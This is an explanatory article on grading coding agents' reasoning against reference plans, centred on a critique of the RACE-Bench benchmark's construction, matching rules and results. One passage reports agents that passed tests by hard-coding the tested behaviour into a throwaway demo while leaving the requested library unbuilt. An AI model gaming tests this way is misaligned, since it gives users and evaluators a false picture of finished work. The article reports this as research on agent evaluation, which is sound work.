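# Grading the reasoning of coding agents against reference plans

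## What a coding agent's trace contains and how agents are usually graded

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model works on a software project by itself, reading files, running commands and editing code to make a requested change. Companies and researchers mostly grade these agents by running tests on the finished code. Some research groups also grade the agent's process. They convert the record of its reasoning and actions into a structured form and compare it with a reference, which describes how the task should go. The reference can be a plan, a set of files or a set of earlier successful runs. A reference written as steps is called a reference plan. In this line of work, alignment means how closely the agent's process matches the reference, not what values the agent has. Alignment also differs from correctness, because an agent can depart from the reference and still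 fix the bug.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, gives it prompts, tools and a loop in which to use them. (Some engineers say "harness", especially for a finished product such as Anthropic's Claude Code.) In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven scaffolds and found the same basic cycle in nine. The scaffold builds a prompt, the model replies, the scaffold runs any tool call in the reply, and the tool's output goes into the next prompt. The smallest of the eleven, mini-SWE-agent, implements this cycle in roughly 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is a command line. It adds every reply and output to a single list of messages, and it stops when the model submits its work or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

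In a repository task, the agent starts with an issue (a bug report or feature request) and a copy of the project's code from before the issue was resolved. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) instructed the model to write a thought and a command at every step. In one example, the model is viewing part of a Python file, writes that it needs to add a check that all the powers are the same, and issues a command that replaces lines 404 to 407.

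An agent's trace, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of its thoughts, tool calls and tool outputs on one task. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) represents a trace as a list of triples, (t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂) and so on, where t is a thought in ordinary language, a is an action such as an edit or a test run, and r is the result of that action. Bouzenia and Pradel collected 120 traces from three agents, with 2,822 triples in total, or about 24 per trace.

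The trace below is invented. The issue behind it reports that `average_hours`, a function in a small timesheet library, crashes on an empty list when it should return 0.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crash comes from `average_hours`. Where is it defined? | Search the project for `def average_hours` | `timesheet/stats.py`, line 12 |
| 2 | I will set out the work first. | Explicit plan, saved with a to-do tool: reproduce the crash; return 0 for an empty list; run the tests | List saved |
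| 3 | Confirm the crash. | Run `average_hours([])` | `ZeroDivisionError`, line 14 |
| 4 | Does any caller rely on this error? | Search for calls to `average_hours` | One call, in `report.py`, which does not catch the error |
| 5 | The code divides by `len(entries)`, which is 0 here. An early return will do. | Edit `stats.py`: insert `if not entries: return 0` | File updated |
| 6 | Check that nothing else broke. | Run `tests/test_stats.py` | 9 tests passed |
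| 7 | The crash is gone. | Submit the patch | Run ends |

Many real traces have nothing like step 2. Whether a plan appears depends partly on the scaffold. For *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two scaffolds on the same 266 tasks and counted the runs that made at least five edits without first calling a planning or to-do tool. These were 49.6% of runs in Claude Code and 0.4% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. So a missing plan is weak evidence that the model did not plan. Log formats also differ. Claude Code may spread a single model response over several log entries, while OpenCode keeps it together. Anyone who compares traces across agents has to convert them to a common form first. Harbor's *Trajectory format* documents one such form, which covers OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent among others.

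### Grading by outcome

The usual way to grade a coding agent comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public history of 12 Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and kept those that the projects' developers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of each change and kept only changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

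The gold patch is the change that the developers accepted. On average, a gold patch in SWE-bench changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, in a project of about 438,000 lines.

To grade an agent, the benchmark's software applies the agent's patch to the project and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it. For the timesheet bug, one such test would call `average_hours([])` and expect 0. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it, like the nine existing tests in step 6. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. Its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves, so an agent that resolves 350 of 500 tasks scores 70%. Grading never compares the agent's patch with the gold patch, and Jimenez and colleagues consider it a strength of the benchmark that a model may find a solution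 the developers did not think of.

Some of the original tasks were unfair. An issue might leave out something the tests required, such as the exact wording of a warning. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers assigned to each. OpenAI removed any task to which at least one reviewer had a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the sample. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks drawn from the remainder, and most of the research on process grading uses it. Almost half of its tasks, 231 by the programmer Simon Willison's count, come from the web framework Django.

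Scores on these benchmarks have risen from near zero to nearly 100% in three years. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench. GPT-4o reached 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking dated 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0%, and ten models score 92% or higher. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it no longer distinguishes between them.

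A score of 97% on SWE-bench Verified is hard to interpret. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, and judged these extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that the issue never mentions. Yet Claude Opus 5, which resolves 97% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, leaves only 15 unresolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Either the reviewers overestimated the difficulty of these tasks, or the model had information that the issues did not give it. The second explanation has some support, since OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce gold patches or task texts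 from memory.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

### The case for grading the process

Better tests would fix some of this, but even a perfect test suite would only show whether an agent passed or failed each task. Shu and colleagues describe a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, that two agents resolved. Claude Code took 10 steps with no failed actions. OpenCode, running a different model, took 49 steps and repeatedly failed and recovered. The resolve rate counts the two runs as equal, but a developer who pays for every step or has to decide which agent to trust with a harder bug would want to know how they differed.

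A failing score is even less informative. Shu and colleagues compared failed and successful runs on the same task and found that some failed runs worked in the wrong files, some reached the right file but missed the relevant function, and some found the function but edited it incorrectly. These failures need different fixes to the agent, but they all score zero. At the function level, the failed run typically diverged from the successful one about 20 steps before the failed run ended.

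A run can also pass by accident, and *AgentLens* (2026) puts 10.7% of passing runs in this class. Some tests check too little. For 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the problem that OpenAI's human reviewers named most often was that an incomplete fix could pass. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a more troubling pattern in agents that were asked for a software library and had the tests available while they worked. The agents passed the tests by writing the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demo, and left the library itself unused or missing.

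Process evidence is still not a good substitute for tests. Shu and colleagues checked every run for what they call a search loop, which is ten or more searches and file reads in a row without an edit or a test. They found one in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones, so a grader who failed every run with a search loop would reject about two in five successful runs. Harder tasks also produce more search loops, whether or not the run succeeds. Shu and colleagues therefore suggest using their measures to supplement the resolve rate and to choose which runs to examine more closely.

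### Reasoning, actions and patches

"Process" covers several things, and the meaning of a grade depends on which of them the grader compares. Suppose the developers of the timesheet library fixed the bug differently from the agent, by writing a small helper function, `safe_divide`, in a new file, `util.py`, and calling it from `average_hours`.

The agent changed one of the two files in the gold patch and wrote none of the same lines, although the code returns 0 for an empty list with either patch. Comparing the content of the final patches takes little effort and leaves little to interpretation, but it penalises the agent for a design choice. Strictly speaking, it is also a comparison of outcomes, though more detailed than a test result.

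Comparing observable actions takes into account the searches, reads and test runs that don't appear in the patch. Bouzenia and Pradel sort actions into eight categories, including exploring files, reproducing the bug, generating a fix and running tests, and a program can do much of this sorting based on which tool the agent called. Actions are hard to dispute, because the agent either ran the tests or didn't. But they don't show the agent's purpose, so the search in step 4 looks the same whether the agent was checking for side effects or had lost track of what it was doing.

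The written reasoning is where the agent gives the purpose of its actions, and it is the only place where the agent explains a diagnosis or rejects an alternative. It is also the least reliable evidence, because a thought can be wrong or unsupported. In step 7, the agent writes that the crash is gone, but it did not rerun `average_hours([])` after the edit, and the nine tests that passed in step 6 had also passed while the bug was there. The claim happens to be true. Bouzenia and Pradel found that thoughts and actions seldom conflict within a step, but that runs where they do are more likely to fail or cost more.

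### Recall, precision and agreement between judges

Whichever object the grader picks, grading usually means comparing a list from the reference with a list from the agent. Say the reference plan for the timesheet bug has three items: find the division in `average_hours`, make an empty list give 0, and move the division into a shared helper. The agent's list, taken from the trace, has five: find the function, reproduce the crash, check the callers, return 0 for an empty list, and run the tests. The first two reference items match items in the agent's list.

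Recall is the share of reference items that the agent covered, here 2 of 3, or 67%. Precision is the share of the agent's items that are in the reference, 2 of 5, or 40%. Over-prediction is the share that are not, 3 of 5, or 60%, so it always equals one minus precision. The over-predicted items here are reproducing the crash, checking the callers and running the tests, which most engineers would call good practice. They are missing from the reference because it describes the solution, not the work of reaching it.

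Recall is easy to raise by including more files, so it means little without precision. Jimenez and colleagues saw this in 2023, when models could not yet search a project well for themselves. They used a keyword search to choose which files to show the model, and measured the search's recall against the files in the gold patch. When they raised the limit on text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments), average recall rose from 29.6% to 51.1%. But Claude 2 could not pick out the right files from the wrong ones, and its resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

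File names can be compared exactly, but two plan steps can mean the same thing in different words, so someone has to decide whether "return 0 for an empty list" is the same step as "make an empty list give 0". In most of this research, an LLM judge decides. This is a language model that receives both items and outputs either whether they match or a quality score. When the lists are short, small differences in the judge's strictness can change the results a lot. If a judge rejected this one pair because the developers used a helper and the agent used an early return, recall would fall from 67% to 33% and precision from 40% to 20%.

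Researchers therefore check the judge against people. The plain measure is the percentage of cases in which the two give the same answer, but that figure flatters a judge when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each call 80 of the same 100 pairs a match, and they agree on 70 matches and 10 non-matches, or 80% of pairs. Two raters who each labeled 80 pairs as matches at random would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had called half of the pairs a match, the same 80% agreement would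 have given a kappa of 0.60. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI states that human reviewers' judgments overlapped with its automated pipeline's categories in 74% of cases. Converting that raw percentage to a kappa would require knowing how often the reviewers and the pipeline each used each category.

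## RACE-Bench: putting the agent's reasoning and the developers' solution into the same form

A trace is hard to compare directly with a gold patch because a trace is a long mixture of thoughts, commands and outputs, while a gold patch is a set of changed lines with no record of how the developers arrived at them. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Repository-Level Code Agents with Intermediate Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put both into the same five-part form, which covers the concepts in a request, its goal, the files to change, the functions to change and the steps of the work. They fill in the form once per task from the developers' accepted change, to create the reference, and once for each agent run. Their benchmark, RACE-Bench, has 528 tasks from 12 Python projects.

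All 528 tasks ask for a new feature. Adding one often takes coordinated changes in several files and functions, so the agent has more to plan than in a bug fix, where it has to find faulty code that already exists. It also has more freedom, because another competent programmer might have put the new code somewhere else or divided it up differently than the developers did.

### From 14,333 pull requests to 528 tasks

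Liu and colleagues collected accepted pull requests from the same 12 projects as SWE-bench and kept the 14,333 that changed test files and linked to at least one issue. The language model DeepSeek then used the title and description of each one to classify it as a new feature, a bug fix, a refactoring or some other kind of change. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 labels and report an accuracy above 99%, which means that all 100 were right. They also rechecked by hand the pull requests labeled as new features and kept 2,931.

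Next, as in the construction of SWE-bench, Liu and colleagues ran the tests with and without each gold patch. They dropped any pull request whose patch fixed no failing test or whose project would not install. About one in five remained, 580 in total. An audit of the references later removed 52 more, leaving 528, or 3.7% of the 14,333.

RACE-Bench gives the agent the fail-to-pass tests together with the request, whereas SWE-bench hides its tests. Showing the tests avoids a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests unfairly require a name that the issue never mentions. It also makes the comparison with the reference fairer, since no agent can plan for a name it has no way to know. The drawback is that an agent can write code to satisfy the tests and neglect the request, as the agents in *Building to the Test* did.

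Running agents on all 528 tasks is expensive, so Liu and colleagues also chose a subset of 100, called RACE-Bench Lite. They first ran three agents on the full benchmark. For each agent k they recorded the resolve rate, pₖ, and the apply rate, aₖ, which is the share of tasks where the agent's patch can go into the project without errors, whether or not it passes the tests. A search program then swapped tasks in and out of the subset S to minimise

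Σₖ [(pₖ(S) − pₖ)² + (aₖ(S) − aₖ)²]

where pₖ(S) and aₖ(S) are the same rates within the subset. The result matches the full benchmark to within 1.2 percentage points on every rate. But the search took no account of the reasoning scores, and these match less well. When one of the agents, TraeAgent, produced patches that applied but failed the tests, its average recall of the functions in the reference was 47% on the full benchmark and 56% on the subset. Only 28 runs in the subset fall into that group, so the gap may be chance, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences on RACE-Bench Lite.

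### The five modules of the reference

Liu and colleagues call the parts of the form modules.

| Module | Contents | Where the reference version comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Concept explanations | Explanations of the specialised terms in the request | DeepSeek, using the request, the developers' discussion and the project's README file |
| Goal expectation | A short summary of the behaviour that the request asks for | DeepSeek, using the same material |
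| Relevant files | The changed files, sorted into necessary code files, other files and test files | The gold patch and repeated test runs |
| Specific tasks | The functions and methods to add, modify or delete, each with its location, its purpose and a mark for whether it is necessary | A program that parses the gold patch, with DeepSeek for purpose and necessity |
| Task steps | An ordered list of essential steps, each with one of five types | DeepSeek, using the specific tasks, the gold patch and the request |

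In this table, a specific task is a single function or method to change, and one benchmark task can contain many.

DeepSeek's instructions forbid any detail of the code in the concept explanations and the goal, so that a description of the request does not give away the solution. But the agent never receives the developers' discussion. If the developers settled an ambiguity there, the reference goal may include a decision that the agent could not have found in the request, although the tests may reveal it.

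Liu and colleagues used tests rather than a model to find out which files were necessary. For each file in the gold patch, they undid only that file's changes and ran the tests. If a test failed, they labeled the file necessary. If every test passed, they put it among the other files, where documentation and changelogs usually end up.

This procedure tests whether the developers' patch needs each file, but another solution may not need the same files. RACE-Bench has no bug fixes, but the procedure would work the same way on the timesheet bug. In the developers' version, `average_hours` in `stats.py` calls `safe_divide` from the new file `util.py`. Without the change to `stats.py`, `average_hours([])` still crashes. Without `util.py`, `stats.py` tries to import a function that doesn't exist, and the tests fail. The procedure therefore marks both files as necessary, even though the agent fixed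 the bug without `util.py`.

Undoing one file at a time can also miss files that matter. If either of two changed files is enough to make the tests pass, undoing one of them breaks nothing, so neither counts as necessary. A file that affects only untested behaviour also counts as unnecessary, like the changelog.

For the specific tasks, a program first parses the changed source files and lists every function or method that the gold patch adds, modifies or deletes. It leaves out classes because they are mostly containers for methods. DeepSeek then uses the request and the nearby code to describe each function's purpose. To decide whether a function is necessary, it is given the fail-to-pass tests and asked whether the project could still reach the intended behaviour without a change to that function. No one checks its answer by undoing the change and running the tests.

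As a result, "necessary" can mean one thing for a file and another for the function inside it. `util.py` is necessary because the developers' patch breaks without it. But if the question about functions is taken literally, `safe_divide` is unnecessary, because `average_hours` could handle the empty list itself, as it does in the agent's patch. The question about functions is fairer to other solutions, but its answer is less reliable because the model has to come up with those solutions.

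DeepSeek writes the task steps last. It has to find the smallest sequence of essential steps, tie each step to at least one specific task, and give each step exactly one type from a closed list:

- introduce new capability
- reuse existing semantics
- change existing semantics
- deprecate or replace behaviour
- enforce constraints or edge cases

"Semantics" here means what the existing code does. For the timesheet bug, the reference might have two steps. One introduces a new capability, a division that returns 0 when the divisor is 0. The other changes existing semantics, so that `average_hours` returns 0 for an empty list.

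The closed list of types keeps the references uniform, but the types overlap. For example, returning 0 for an empty list both changes what `average_hours` does and handles an edge case. Two careful readers could choose different types for this step, and the choice affects the score because RACE-Bench only matches steps of the same type. The types also cover only code changes, so they leave out investigation and testing. This excludes much of the agent's work in the timesheet trace, such as reproducing the crash.

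Liu and colleagues call the completed form "Reasoning Ground Truth" and interpret a match with it as alignment with human reasoning. But no developer wrote this reasoning down; a model reconstructed it from the request and the finished patch. The patch doesn't show the failed attempts or rejected designs that came before it, so the reference is closer to an explanation of the developers' solution than to an account of how they found it.

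### Auditing the references

GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, audited the references for all 580 candidates. It checked that the concept explanations and the goal fitted the request, that the specific tasks marked as necessary were necessary and had accurate purposes, and that every step was distinct and essential, meaning the request would be impossible to satisfy without it. This resembles the procedure for files, except that GPT-5.2 judged by reading and ran no tests.

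One of the references it accepted belongs to xarray-9453. The xarray library handles labeled arrays, and its `DataTree` type arranges datasets in a tree. The change let programmers write `del tree["name"]` by adding a `__delitem__` method, which removes a variable or a child node, according to xarray's documentation. A model is unlikely to misread a request for one well-known operation.

GPT-5.2 rejected the reference for sympy-12171. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and this request concerned the part that translates formulas into code for the program Mathematica. The translator was supposed to write both derivatives and numbers with exponents in Mathematica's notation, where Python's `1.0e-4` becomes `1.0*^-4`. An older version of the translator's source code has a method for derivatives but none for numbers with exponents, and the same is true of a later copy of SymPy's *Mathematica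 code printer*. So the developers probably accepted a patch that handled only derivatives. A reference derived from that patch would omit the function for numbers with exponents. An agent that completed the whole request would then list a function that isn't in the reference, and its score for over-prediction would get worse.

Two of the researchers checked the audit by inspecting 100 references, 50 that GPT-5.2 had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. After settling their own disagreements, they agreed with GPT-5.2 on 96. Because GPT-5.2's verdicts were evenly split, chance agreement is 50% whatever the researchers' verdicts were, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92, which is very high agreement.

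The audit removed only 52 references, so the researchers checked nearly all of those but fewer than one in ten of the 528 that passed. Their check is therefore less informative about how many bad references remain in the benchmark, which its users need to know. If all four disagreements concerned accepted references, the error rate among these would be 8%, or about 42 of the 528, but it is probably much lower if none did.

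The audit also asked only whether each reference described the request and one solution to it properly. GPT-5.2 did not look for other good solutions, and it did not check whether a programmer could work from the steps. (SWE-RPG, another benchmark with reference plans, tests its plans by having a model write code from them.)

### Extracting the agent's side

When a run ends, a language model called the summarizer reads the exchanges between the scaffold and the agent's model and sorts what it finds into the same five modules. Liu and colleagues use DeepSeek V3.2 for this. Agents expose their reasoning in very different ways, and a common form makes it possible to compare them. AutoCodeRover, for example, navigates a project through the structure of its code, while mini-SWE-agent only issues commands.

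The score depends on how the summarizer interprets the trace. In step 4 of the timesheet trace, the agent finds a call to `average_hours` in `report.py`, sees that it needs no change and moves on. A summarizer would include `report.py` if it listed every file the agent considered relevant, but not if it listed only the files the agent intended to change. The reference contains only changed files, so the longer list would make the agent look less precise. When the researchers inspected 100 cases, they checked the references but not the summaries of agents' traces.

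DeepSeek wrote much of the reference, summarizes the traces, and is the model inside all three agents on the full benchmark. A model may describe a change in similar words each time, which would make a match more likely regardless of the quality of the reasoning. This should not affect the ranking of the three agents much, since they all use the same model, but it could make comparisons with agents that use other models less fair.

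The agent's form draws on its patch as well as its trace. If the patch applies, Liu and colleagues infer the files, specific tasks and steps from it, as they did with the gold patch, and add them to what the summarizer found. They call this back-inference, and it does not require the patch to pass the tests. Across the three agents, 1,431 of 1,584 runs on the full benchmark produced a patch that applied, so back-inference contributed to the form in about nine runs out of ten.

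To see the effect, suppose that a second agent works on the timesheet bug and writes no thoughts at all. It searches for `average_hours`, inserts `if not entries: return 0` and submits. Its patch is identical to that of the original agent, which had diagnosed the crash, written a plan and checked for side effects. Back-inference would give something like this:

| Module | Reference | Original agent | Silent agent |
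|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant files | `stats.py`, `util.py` | `stats.py` | `stats.py` |
| Specific tasks | Modify `average_hours`; add `safe_divide` | Modify `average_hours` | Modify `average_hours` |
| Task steps | Add a division that returns 0 when the divisor is 0; make `average_hours` return 0 for an empty list | Make `average_hours` return 0 for an empty list | Make `average_hours` return 0 for an empty list |

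The entries for the two agents are the same because they come from the same patch. The original agent's diagnosis and plan earn it no extra credit in these three modules, and could lower its score if the summarizer also lists `report.py` from the written trace. Both agents lose credit for `util.py` and `safe_divide` because of a design choice, just as they would if a program compared their patch directly with the developers'.

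Only the concept explanations and the goal depend entirely on the trace. The agents in the experiment almost never explained a concept in writing, so in practice the goal is the only module that tests what an agent wrote in its trace. The scores for files, specific tasks and steps mostly measure how closely the agent's patch resembles the developers' patch, after a program and a model have described both in the same vocabulary. These scores are more detailed than a test result and can show that a failed patch left out a function or changed files unnecessarily, but a low step score isn't evidence that the agent planned badly.

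Results from RACE-Bench Lite fit this reading. When Liu and colleagues ran TraeAgent with GPT-5.2 instead of DeepSeek, the model more often issued commands without explaining them first, and it used 78% fewer tokens. Yet among patches that applied but failed the tests, average recall of the specific tasks rose from 56% to 69%. This group includes only 13 GPT-5.2 runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 wrote patches closer to the developers' while putting less of its reasoning into words.

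Liu and colleagues have good reason to use the patch, because an agent may rely on reasoning that it never writes down. Grading only the written reasoning would lower the scores of agents that are brief or that run in a scaffold that doesn't encourage written plans. A patch is also solid evidence for some of the information the form requires. For example, an agent that edited `average_hours` clearly identified that function as a place to make a change.

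For the purposes and steps, however, a model has to guess why the agent made each edit. Liu and colleagues argue for grading the process partly because an agent can pass the tests by coincidence, with reasoning that doesn't support its patch. Back-inference tends to hide such cases. Suppose an agent wrongly decides that `average_hours` crashes on entries with missing hours, and adds `if not entries: return 0`, believing that it skips them. The line happens to fix the real bug. A model that sees only the patch and the request will describe the edit as returning 0 for an empty list, which is a sensible step that the agent never had in mind. If the summarizer also recorded the agent's mistaken idea, that idea would count as one extra step, but the agent would still get credit for the correct one.

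When a patch doesn't apply, only the trace is available. This happened in 20 runs of AutoCodeRover, 22 of mini-SWE-agent and 111 of TraeAgent. Many of TraeAgent's failures had little to do with its ideas for the patch. It would open an interactive Python session, or a file viewer that waits for a keystroke, and never exit. An agent that had chosen the right functions before its session froze would get credit only for what it had written down by then, while an agent that finished would get credit for everything in its patch. Liu and colleagues therefore report the scores of failed runs both with and without the patches that did not apply.

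## RACE-Bench: scoring the match and reading the results

RACE-Bench scores each run by counting the entries that match between the developers' form and the agent's. The choice of matching rules greatly affects the scores.

### The matching rules

For files, recall is the share of the reference's necessary files that appear in the agent's list. Over-prediction is the share of the agent's files that are irrelevant.

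For specific tasks, which are single functions or methods, Liu and colleagues apply a different rule depending on the kind of change:

1. If the developers modified or deleted a function, the agent's entry must have exactly the same name and location.
2. If the developers added a function, the program first looks for an entry with the same name and location. If there is none, a language model compares the purposes of the functions and decides whether one of the agent's does the same job.

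The second rule is more lenient because two programmers often choose different names for a new function. But an agent that puts the new behaviour into a different existing function gets no credit, even if that function is just as good a place for it.

An agent's step matches a reference step if it passes three checks. The two steps must have the same type, such as "introduce new capability", and must be tied to at least one of the same functions. If both conditions hold, a language model decides whether the agent's step covers the intent of the reference step.

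The other two modules rely on a model's judgment. For concepts, RACE-Bench measures how many of the reference's concepts the agent explained and how many of its explanations were right. For the goal, the model rates the agent's understanding of the request out of 10.

Suppose the timesheet library receives a request to export reports as CSV, a plain-text format for tables. The developers add a function `to_csv` and modify `main`, which reads the user's options. The agent also modifies `main`, but it calls its new function `export_csv`. The program matches `main` by name and location, and the model matches the two new functions by purpose. The reference has four steps:

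| Reference step | Agent's closest step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write entries as CSV (new capability, `to_csv`) | Write entries as CSV (new capability, `export_csv`) | Match |
| Use the library's existing time format (reuse existing semantics, `to_csv`) | None | No match |
| Accept "csv" as an option (change existing semantics, `main`) | Accept "csv" as an option (change existing semantics, `main`) | Match |
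| Refuse to export an empty timesheet (enforce constraints, `main`) | Show an error if there is nothing to export (change existing semantics, `main`) | No match, because the types differ |

The agent's other two steps are to write a header row and to put quotation marks around project names that contain commas. Two of its five steps match. Recall is 2/4 (50%), precision is 2/5 (40%), and over-prediction is 3/5 (60%).

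In the last row, the agent did what the developers did, but the summarizer gave the agent's step a different type, so the judge never compared the two steps. If the types had been the same, the steps would probably have matched, which would raise recall to 75% and lower over-prediction to 40% without any change to the code.

### Results for three agents

Liu and colleagues tested AutoCodeRover, TraeAgent and mini-SWE-agent on all 528 tasks, running each agent on DeepSeek V3.2 with one attempt per task. The table gives averages over all runs, including those whose patches did not apply.

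| | AutoCodeRover | TraeAgent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 28.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Goal score (out of 10) | 9.34 | 9.51 | 9.25 |
| Recall of files | 84.0% | 74.6% | 89.0% |
| Recall of functions | 67.5% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| Recall of steps | 39.7% | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Over-prediction of files | 6.7% | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| Over-prediction of functions | 25.5% | 33.4% | 20.8% |
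| Over-prediction of steps | 57.9% | 65.2% | 58.4% |

The resolve rates of any two of the three agents on RACE-Bench differ by at least 17 percentage points, so their order is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by only 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable.

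The resolve rates are already dated, however. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V3.2 (released December 2025) in mini-SWE-agent on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. It resolved 43% of them, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (released September 2026) resolved 64%.

The same model resolves 29% of tasks in one scaffold and 70% in another. This is surprising because Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found that the gap between scaffolds running the same Claude model shrank from 19.4 to 3.8 to 0.9 points over three generations of models. Part of the gap on RACE-Bench comes from TraeAgent's frozen sessions. Among patches that applied, 67% of TraeAgent's passed the tests, close to mini-SWE-agent's 73%. AutoCodeRover's patches nearly always applied, but only 30% of those passed. It also trailed with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, resolving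 37% of the 100 tasks in RACE-Bench Lite, compared with 71% for mini-SWE-agent and 77% for TraeAgent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to AutoCodeRover's strict way of navigating code, which limits what any model can do.

The agents almost never explained a concept from the request. AutoCodeRover did so in 1 run of 528, mini-SWE-agent in 5 and TraeAgent in 9. Liu and colleagues infer from the high goal scores that the agents understood the concepts anyway. This is plausible, but the goal score is weak evidence for it because the score is nearly the same whether or not the patch succeeds. TraeAgent averages 9.57 for the goal when its patch applies but fails the tests, and 9.54 when its patch succeeds. The request is also part of the agent's prompt, so a summarizer could describe the goal well by paraphrasing the request.

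### The fall from files to steps

Mini-SWE-agent's recall falls from 89.0% for files to 75.1% for functions and 44.5% for steps, and the other two agents show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues call this a "waterfall-style degradation" and conclude that agents understand what a request asks for but have trouble turning it into concrete steps.

The matching rules would produce such a fall even if the agents planned well. To match, a file needs only the right path, a modified function also needs the right name, and a step needs the right type, an overlapping function and the right intent. If the agent misses a function, it can also fail to match the steps that depend on it.

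Comparing successful and failed runs helps test the explanation. When mini-SWE-agent's patch passes the tests, its recall falls by 31 points between functions and steps, from 84.1% to 52.7%. When its patch applies but fails the tests, recall falls by 30 points, from 58.0% to 28.1%. For all three agents, the fall in points is at least as large in successful runs as in failed ones. Relative to its starting value, recall falls more in failed runs, so poor planning may contribute. But most of the fall also occurs in successful runs, where the agent's plan was good enough to produce working code.

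### Failed patches compared with successful ones

Liu and colleagues' main finding about failure is that patches that apply but fail the tests have 35.7% lower recall and 94.1% higher over-prediction than successful patches. Each figure is an average of nine relative changes, one for each combination of three agents and three modules. The underlying values are these, with successful patches first and failed ones second:

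| | AutoCodeRover | TraeAgent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of files | 96.1% → 81.4% | 95.5% → 64.0% | 95.4% → 74.7% |
| Recall of functions | 85.3% → 61.3% | 85.8% → 47.2% | 84.1% → 58.0% |
| Recall of steps | 56.5% → 32.9% | 51.5% → 21.4% | 52.7% → 28.1% |
| Over-prediction of files | 3.4% → 8.4% | 32.1% → 56.8% | 3.9% → 6.9% |
| Over-prediction of functions | 13.6% → 31.1% | 14.9% → 37.7% | 14.1% → 32.6% |
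| Over-prediction of steps | 44.7% → 65.5% | 53.8% → 74.2% | 50.8% → 75.3% |

Every score is worse for the failed patches, so the direction of the finding is clear. Its size is harder to judge from the averages, because a small change from a low starting value can be a large percentage. AutoCodeRover's over-prediction of files rises by only 5 points, which is a 147% increase. Mini-SWE-agent's rises by 3 points and TraeAgent's by almost 25, yet both are 77% increases.

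On average, recall is 26 percentage points lower in failed patches and over-prediction is 17 points higher. The headline figures suggest that unnecessary changes distinguish failed patches much more than missing changes do, but these differences suggest the opposite.

The same problem affects the claim that step alignment is the strongest predictor of success. Liu and colleagues base it on the relative fall in recall, which averages 49.0% for steps, 34.7% for functions and 23.3% for files. In percentage points, however, recall falls most for functions, by an average of 30, compared with 26 for steps and 22 for files. Neither calculation directly measures how well alignment predicts success. That would require guessing from each run's scores whether its patch passed, and counting how often the guess was right.

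A comparison between agents also counts against the claim. Weighting the table's averages by the number of patches in each group gives a step recall of 40% for AutoCodeRover's patches that applied and 41% for TraeAgent's. Their file recall is also close, at 86% and 85%. Yet TraeAgent's patches passed the tests more than twice as often. Many of AutoCodeRover's failed patches must therefore change the right functions in the wrong way. The form records which functions an agent changed and for what purpose, but not whether the code inside them works.

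### Do mismatches cause failures?

File recall is linked to success, and is low in failed patches, partly because of how a necessary file is defined. A file is necessary if the developers' patch needs its changes to pass the tests, so an agent's patch that leaves it out will fail the same tests unless the agent finds a different solution.

Successful and failed runs also cover different tasks. A request that needs ten new functions in five files gives the agent many more opportunities to differ from the reference than a request that needs one, and it is probably harder to resolve. Difficulty could therefore lower recall and raise the failure rate even if neither recall nor failure affected the other.

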